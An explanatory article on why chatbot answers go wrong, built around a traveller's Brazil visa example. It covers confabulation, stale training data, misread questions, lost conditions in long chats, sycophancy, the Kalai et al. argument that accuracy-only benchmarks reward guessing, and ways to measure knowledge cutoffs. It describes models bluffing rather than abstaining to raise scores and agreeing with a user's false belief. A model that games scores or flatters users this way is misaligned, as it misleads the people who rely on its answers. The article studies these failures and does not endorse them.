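# Why fluent language model answers go wrong: invention, outdated knowledge, misread questions, long conversations and personalisation

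## How a chatbot answer is produced and the ways it can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT combine one or more of these models with a chat window, web access and other software. People use them to look up medicines, contracts and travel rules, and the answers are nearly always clear and well organised, whether or not they are correct. Some wrong answers contain invented facts. Others repeat a rule that has since changed, answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, ignore a condition the user set earlier in the conversation, or are skewed by what the product has stored about the user. Researchers disagree about what causes these errors, and so about how to reduce them, but their explanations all build on how a model produces text.

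### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until the draw yields a marker for the end of the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

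$$P(w_1,\ldots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text so far reads "The visa fee in dollars is", and the model gives "80" a probability of 0.5, "160" a probability of 0.2, and other numbers the rest. Half of all runs will continue with 80 and one in five with 160, and a sensible sentence follows either way. This is why the same question can bring different answers on different tries. (A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token.)

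The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in its network. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

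The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant, since it may well follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples chosen to make it a better assistant, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward goes to outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it goes to correct results on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply.

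A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how the extra reasoning can change an answer. It describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube" and gave a tidy justification for each line, explaining that the cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before settling on the correct answer, a coffee bean.

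### Why a false answer reads like a true one

Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution from those. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow, but birthdays follow no such pattern. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its face, however many photographs it has. Similarly, "The fee is 80 dollars" and "The fee is 65 dollars" are equally good English, and they differ only in the amount, a single token where general patterns of language help least.

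Later training encourages correct answers, but unevenly, because some answers are easier to check than others. A program can check a sum. A person comparing two travel plans can see at once which is better organised, but would have to look up the visa rule to know which is right. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They reject the explanation that producing one word at a time is to blame, because human speakers do that too.

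### What the weights hold and what the model reads

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes it as probability distributions rather than precise records. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model has a training cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

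Context is all the text the model reads before it answers. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) calls it the "visible token sequence". It includes the product's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation, any documents fetched by a web search and any stored notes on the user. The model can copy a date that appears in the context, but it has to reconstruct one it saw only during training.

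A model uses its weights and the context in the same calculation, and a reader cannot tell from a finished sentence which of them supplied a fact. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, and that the weights can hold conflicting versions of a fact.

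Brazil's visa rule for American visitors can produce such conflicts. *Brazil now requires visas for tourists from Australia, Canada, USA* (Almeida, 2024) reported on 4 April 2024 that the requirement would begin the following week, after the government had missed a first deadline in January. The government then postponed it by another year. *Brazil starts requiring visas for citizens of US, Canada, Australia* (Almeida, 2025) gave the date it took effect, 10 April 2025. Text from those years therefore contains three start dates, all stated with the same confidence, alongside older pages from when Americans needed no visa.

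### One request, five failures

Suppose a woman in Chicago with a US passport wants to spend ten days in Brazil early in 2027 with her 15-year-old daughter, also a US citizen. She asks a chatbot to plan the trip and list what they need to enter the country. Both need an electronic visa, which costs 80.90 US dollars and covers stays of up to 90 days. The Rio Times' *Brazil Visa for US Citizens 2026* (2026) gives the same terms as of October 2026. The Brazilian government's *Electronic Visitor Visa (e-Visa)* page lists additional documents for applicants under 18, including a birth certificate and an authorisation signed by both parents. The wrong replies below are fictional, and any of them would look like competent advice.

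A *confabulation* is a specific, plausible and false statement that the model produces when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The woman might read that the fee is 65 dollars and that the consulate in Chicago issues the visa within six working days. The exact figures make the reply look researched.

An *outdated answer* was once true and no longer is. "US citizens can visit Brazil as tourists for up to 90 days without a visa" was correct until April 2025. The model didn't invent this claim, and a reader who checked it online could find old but reputable pages that support it.

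An *answer to a different question* can be true in every line. Suppose the woman asks whether it is quicker to post the passports to the consulate or to take them there. The reply compares postal times with queues and recommends going in person. That would be sensible for a visa that needs paper, but the application for Brazil's is entirely online, so the right answer is "neither". People make the same kind of slip when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate errors that models make despite having the relevant knowledge. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports a real case, in which a Spanish couple missed their flight to Puerto Rico because ChatGPT's visa advice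 had left out the ESTA. The United States requires this online authorisation from visitors who travel without a visa, so the couple needed it to board even though they did not need a visa.

*Loss of earlier conditions* occurs only in long conversations. The woman gave her daughter's age in her first message. Forty messages later, after discussing hotels, beaches and a change of dates, she asks for a final checklist, and the chatbot lists a passport, photograph, form and fee. The list is correct for two adults but doesn't account for the daughter's age. The age may still be in the context, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models increasingly fail to use relevant information as their inputs grow.

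*Distortion by information about the user* is the failure that the user is least likely to mind. Some products keep notes on a person and add them to the context of new conversations. If a note describes the woman as a seasoned traveller who hates paperwork, the reply may call the visa a formality that she can settle the night before the flight, even though the government's page allows a few days for it. This can also happen without a stored note. If she writes that she is fairly sure Americans don't need a visa, the reply may agree with her. Agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy.

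A single wrong sentence rarely shows which failure produced it. *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (OECD, 2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes an Australian marketing strategist who missed a conference because ChatGPT had wrongly told him he didn't need a visa for Chile. ChatGPT could have repeated an outdated rule, invented one, or given the rule for a different passport. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, such as the age of the fact, the wording of the question or the length of the conversation.

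### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Most papers call an invented statement a hallucination. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. They propose "confabulation", the clinical word for producing a false memory with no intention to deceive. Doctors see it in dementia, in Wernicke-Korsakoff's syndrome and after brain injuries. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes these patients as filling gaps in memory with details that fit the rest of their lives, and typically believing the result. A language model also fills gaps with plausible details, but the comparison does not extend to believing them.

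The newer word has drawbacks too. Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand it, and *Confabulation* (2024) notes that both terms are borrowed from psychiatry and liken software to a human being. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

Some papers give "confabulation" different, narrower meanings, so the rates they report can count different mistakes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word only for confident errors that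 persist through every rephrasing and sampling setting they try. If any equivalent prompt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. By their test, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, not a confabulation.

### Accuracy, errors, abstentions and consistency

On questions with one right answer, a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly, its error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and its abstention rate is the share it does not answer, for instance by replying that it does not know. The three rates add up to 100%.

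Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A guesses at the other 40 and gets them all wrong, while Model B gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Their accuracy is the same, but Model A gives users four times as many false answers. OpenAI reports results for a similar pair of real models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

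| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (imaginary) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B (imaginary) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. The woman in Chicago would have to check a government website if the model abstained, but she might miss her flight if it gave a wrong answer. Abstaining lets a model avoid inventing things, though a model that always answered "I don't know" would be useless despite its error rate of zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues from the theory of computation that every model must hallucinate somewhere, but its proof about undecidable questions lets the model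 answer only yes or no, with no option to abstain.

Research papers often blur these categories. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. When a paper counts abstentions as hallucinations, a model that declines to answer looks as bad as one that confidently gives a wrong answer.

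Consistency is the degree to which repeated answers to the same question agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn. Such disagreement suggests that the answers are not based on firm knowledge. Checking consistency requires comparing the answers' meaning, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

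However, getting the same answer on every try is little evidence that the answer is correct. A model trained mostly on text written before April 2025 could wrongly tell the woman ten times out of ten that she needs no visa for Brazil.

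## The view that models invent answers because guessing is rewarded

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, though it could have replied each time that it did not know. Kalai and colleagues attribute such behaviour to pretraining, which produces a model that has to guess at some facts, and to the tests developers then use to judge their models, which favour a guess over an admission of ignorance. They released the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

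### Writing valid answers and recognising them

A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, because it would assign the true ones a high probability. So where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, writing only true ones must also be hard. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality.

We can divide all the plausible texts on a subject into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. If the subject is one person's birthday in a fixed format, $V$ contains the sentence with the right date and $E$ contains the 364 with wrong dates. We also make the generous assumption that the training data contains no errors.

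Now imagine an exam that repeats a single question: is this text valid? Half of the items are valid texts of the kind the model trained on, and the other half are random picks from $E$. A language model can sit this exam without further training. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that a text the model writes itself is an error. Then

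$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

A base model makes errors in its writing at least twice as often as it misjudges items in the exam, if we ignore the two corrections at the end.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake the model can make in the exam: accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, so accepting $k$ of them adds $k/(2|E|)$ to the model's exam error rate. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so when it writes, it produces one of these $k$ errors with a probability of at least $k/|E|$, which is twice as much. If the valid texts it rejects make up a share $u$ of real text, they add $u/2$ to its exam error rate. A well-calibrated model gives all the texts it rejects a total probability of about $u$ as well. The valid texts among them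 account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because none has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the rest of $u$ falls on errors.

For example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This is wrong for every valid item and right for every error, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

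The correction $|V|/|E|$ is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays, but it equals 1 for a true-or-false question, so the inequality guarantees nothing there. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options. In that version, the factor is $2(1-1/C)$ instead of 2, both corrections disappear, and the misclassification rate becomes the lowest that any model of the given type could reach.

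The correction $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often real text passes the $1/|E|$ threshold and how often the model's own output does. If 70% of real sentences pass and 80% of the model's do, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops by ten percentage points. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the passing texts by one common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have found such a simple improvement. OpenAI's measurements of its older model GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

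The inequality covers any error that is hard to recognise, whether or not a fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt was enough to work out the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poor at the task, partly because it receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's training data.

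### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's minimum error rate by counting how many appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, presented an earlier form of this result that left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

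The number of facts that a model has seen once indicates how many it has not seen at all, even though it could have memorised the ones it saw. If you remove one statement at random from a large pile of birthday statements, you will find the same person in the rest of the pile unless that person appeared only once. The share of once-seen statements is therefore a good estimate of how often the next question will concern someone absent from the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. For a person the model has never read about, any date it names will be wrong 364 times in 365.

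In full, with $N$ training examples of which a share $\mathrm{sr}$ appear only once, and at least $|E|$ wrong answers per question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Because of the third term on the right, the bound is strong only for very large collections. With a billion birthday statements and a once-seen share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19%, less any miscalibration. With a million statements, it is below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the once-seen share, so the minimum can't be much higher than they say.

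This problem hardly affects capital cities. There are only about 200 of them, and reference works, news reports and school materials repeat them so often that few appear only once in the training data. The preprint's own example is Einstein's birthday, which large models rarely get wrong. This suggests that a model is more likely to give the traveller in Chicago the right fee for a Brazilian visa, which appears on many pages, than the right handling time at one consulate.

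The theorem assumes that facts are independent and that users ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. Neither assumption is quite true. Someone who already knows Einstein's birthday doesn't need to ask for it, and obscure things probably make up a larger share of a chatbot's questions than of its training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions don't hold.

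### Whether every model must confabulate

Everything so far concerns base models. Some computer scientists make the stronger claim that no model of any kind can be free of confabulation. Mohsin and colleagues use two ideas from the theory of computation to argue for this claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

One is diagonalisation. If we number all possible models and all possible prompts, we can define the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the reply of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. The other idea starts from undecidable problems, of which the best known is the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. A language model is a program too, so it must fail on infinitely many of these questions.

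The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary factual questions, such as how much a visa costs. The diagonalisation argument defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong, and it holds even if a model is right on a billion other prompts. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The halting argument also fails once a model may abstain. A program can run another program for an hour, answer "it stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, and never say anything false.

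Kalai and colleagues make the same reply with a simpler system, a database of questions and answers connected to a calculator. It answers only questions that the database or calculator covers, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, and it doesn't contradict their inequality, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text, which makes $\delta$ very large. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models.

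A more serious difficulty with abstaining is that it can leave out valid answers. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or leave out some valid text. Developers can choose which way a model errs, and the wrong answers that users see are partly the result of that choice.

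### Why tests reward a guess

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, it is better for a model to admit uncertainty than to confidently give information that may be wrong. Later training could in principle teach a model to follow that rule, but Kalai and colleagues think progress is slow because nearly every important benchmark rewards guessing instead.

A test scored only on accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points from answering and 0 from abstaining. Answering has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, and even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. So a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts, although the second is the better source of information.

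The preprint examines ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details. Language models used as graders also occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

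Researchers have built many special tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help. They compare the problem with a chatbot's habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to remove that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, but declining to answer lowers scores on almost all of them.

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, through developers who care about scores when they decide which training methods to keep and which version to release. Reinforcement learning can have a more direct effect if it rewards only the right result, since the model then faces the same choice during training. This is plausible, but the preprint supports it with reasoning about incentives, not a training experiment. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, described the same incentive for models and the companies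 that train them. It added that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing a new software feature. A user can run the code to see whether it works, but a plausible date is harder to check.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. With a penalty of 3 points, the model that is 60% sure expects

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

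from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. In general, if an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering pays only when the model's confidence is above $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) School examiners have long known the trick. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have used penalties of this kind, as did the American SAT in earlier years.

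Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for errors in each question's instructions, an arrangement known as an open rubric, or "explicit confidence targets" in the preprint. Without a stated penalty, a model lacks the information to set its level of caution, and developers will argue over whether the hidden threshold was fair. With one, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when confidence is above the stated level and otherwise abstain. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions under several penalties and seeing whether errors fall as the penalty rises. They do not have to ask the model for a percentage, which would produce stilted replies, such as that it is 1/365 certain of a date.

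Kalai and colleagues also propose adding the penalties to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so that models no longer lose points for caution on the tests developers already care about.

Even a very small penalty for errors can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only correct answers count, although it makes far more errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a full point deducted, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 out of a possible 100, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both with zero. These scores are recalculated from answers the models had already given, so they don't show how the models would have behaved if the question had stated the penalty.

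Open rubrics can help only if a model has some usable internal signal of doubt, so they do little about errors it has no doubts about. A model that is 95% sure of Brazil's old visa rule would state it even if a wrong answer lost 9 points. Kalai and colleagues also exclude misread requests from their definition of an error. Their theory doesn't count a reply about mobile phones as an error when the user asked about phones and meant landlines. The theory covers only confabulation, so the other failures need other explanations.

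### What current error rates show

If training can strengthen or weaken a model's habit of guessing, models with similar knowledge should differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, allows this comparison. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

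These are not shares of all questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The test also has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which amounts to a penalty of one point per error. The published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores give a rough estimate of how many of all the questions each model gets wrong, and of how it would score under heavier penalties. The table shows these results for four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test. The figures for wrong answers and for penalties of 3 and 9 are estimated from rounded numbers, as are Fable's hallucination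 rate and Opus's accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (penalty 1) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is best on accuracy and on the net score. At a penalty of 3 it is level with the two Gemini models, and at 9 Gemini 4 Argon moves from last place to first. The most reliable model therefore depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking. Someone settling a bet might prefer Claude Fable 5.2. The traveller in Chicago has more reason to choose Argon, because it rarely gives a false answer, though it leaves about half the questions without a full one.

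The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the right answer to every question it now leaves unanswered or answers only in part. It would be more useful and make no more errors, but its rate would rise from about 57% to 100%, because only wrong answers would remain in the denominator. The rate is also calculated over harder questions for strong models, since the questions they miss are often ones that nearly every model misses.

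Still, the gaps are too large for differences in knowledge to explain. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that recognising the limits of its knowledge can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in it, whereas one that has learned a little must assess how reliable each of its answers is. The same model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the rate on the earlier question set fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

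Such figures make it hard to argue that a capable model must confabulate at a high rate. They are weaker evidence that developers chose those rates, because they do not show what changed in training. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but the rate includes every wrong answer, even one that the model learned from an inaccurate web page and gives with full confidence. The choice of questions also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September. A month later it was 4%, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

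The firm's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives some idea of how far scoring has changed. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. With those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results gains from an extra guess only if the guess is at least about 58% likely to be right, whereas any guess could help if only accuracy counted. The 48-point gap in hallucination rate between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lowers Astra's index score by 2.4 points, which is noticeable when the leading models are only a few points apart. Even so, Astra overtook Carbon in the ranking, with a hallucination rate nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Kalai and colleagues would expect this while most other benchmarks still give full marks for a lucky guess. A firmer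 test of their explanation would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for errors, and compare how often they guess.

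## The view that models lack current information

Penalties for wrong answers do little about facts that have changed since a model learned them, such as Brazil's old visa rule. On this view, the model goes wrong because the text it learned from is out of date, and the remedy is to supply newer text.

### How a correct answer expires

Suppose A coached a football club from 2016 until June 2024, when B took over, and C replaced B in March 2026. A developer stops collecting training data in December 2025 and releases a model in May 2026, and people are still using it in December 2026. "B" was the right answer to who coaches the club when the data ended, but it had been wrong for two months when the model was released and for nine months by December.

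*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists similar gaps for real models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and describes its knowledge as reliable up to February 2025, eight months earlier.

A database could store a start date and an end date for each of a club's coaches, but nothing in a model's weights marks a fact as expired. A 2019 match report might refer to A as "the club's coach" without indicating when that will stop being true. Training on that sentence makes A's name slightly more probable after words about the club's coach. The model can still learn that clubs change coaches often, and it could give a dated answer, such as "As of late 2025, the coach was B", which would remain correct in later years.

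### Three wrong names for the coach

In December 2026 the right answer is C, and a wrong answer could name A, B or somebody else.

"B" was true at the cutoff. No text from before December 2025 could have supplied C's name, so only newer information can correct this error.

The answer "A" was already out of date at the cutoff. The training data covered B's first eighteen months in the job, but also A's eight years. Suppose it contained 800 articles that name A as coach and 150 that name B. A model that reproduced those proportions would answer "A" 84% of the time. Developers could reduce this error without any newer text by giving more weight to recent articles.

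"D", who never coached the club, is a confabulation. The other two names are outdated answers.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly labels stale recall separately from confabulation in six small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the earliest cutoff (September 2022), produced the most of both. An old model may therefore invent answers as well as repeat outdated ones, although Llama 2 also got more questions about years after its cutoff than the other models did.

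A medical case shows how an outdated answer can go unnoticed. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers required action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge seems to end. The model relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and gave no sign that they might be out of date. The example is only partly a case of outdated knowledge, because an EU limit doesn't replace an American one, but a European employer who followed the advice could leave workers with too much lead in their blood.

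People tend to notice outdated advice about software sooner. In April 2023 the developers of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, removed the function `DataFrame.append`, which tutorials had used for years. If a model still recommends it, code that uses it will stop with an error message on a current version of pandas.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that a single cutoff date can hide large differences between parts of the training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured a model's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well:

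$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\ldots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose version has the lowest perplexity, because the model's predictions fit that version best.

For the RedPajama model, that month fell in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose newer editions still contain a lot of old material. The developers' software for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. In the same way, the club's page from A's time could remain on a dozen other websites, while the page that names B appears once.

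Models trained on a dataset called the Pile had a sharp effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The Pile includes that copy three times by design. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. Developers can therefore address the answer "A", but not "B".

The stated cutoff date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that it may refer only to pretraining, while later training on people's preferences adds a little newer information. A model whose weights stay unchanged after release cannot have learned anything from after its release date.

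### Measuring where knowledge ends

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find cutoffs from a model's answers alone. They used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the exact date of an actor's death. Each model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know", and another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the reply 0, 1 or 2 against the right answer. An algorithm then searched the scores, in order of date, for abrupt drops in the average. It counted a drop only if doing so improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty, which stopped it from treating every bad week as a cutoff.

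Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The model's average score fell twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions about those periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text.

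The later break fits Anthropic's date well, but the earlier one is harder to interpret. Eleven of the models tested, from nine companies, have a break in the second half of February 2023. Those companies are unlikely to have all finished a training stage in the same fortnight. They may have used the same archive of web pages, or the questions may become harder at that point.

Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't help much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, but Pęzik and colleagues list a developer-stated cutoff of July 2024 and measured one of September 2023. Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer once their knowledge has run out. After each model's last measured break, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, gpt-oss-120b 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. So a lack of current information explains why a model can't give the right answer,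 but not why some models decline far more often than others.

FinCutBench applies the same idea to newer models. Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and American economies and financial markets for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts high, falls, and then stays low. The boundary is the first month at the low level. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how far the boundary moved.

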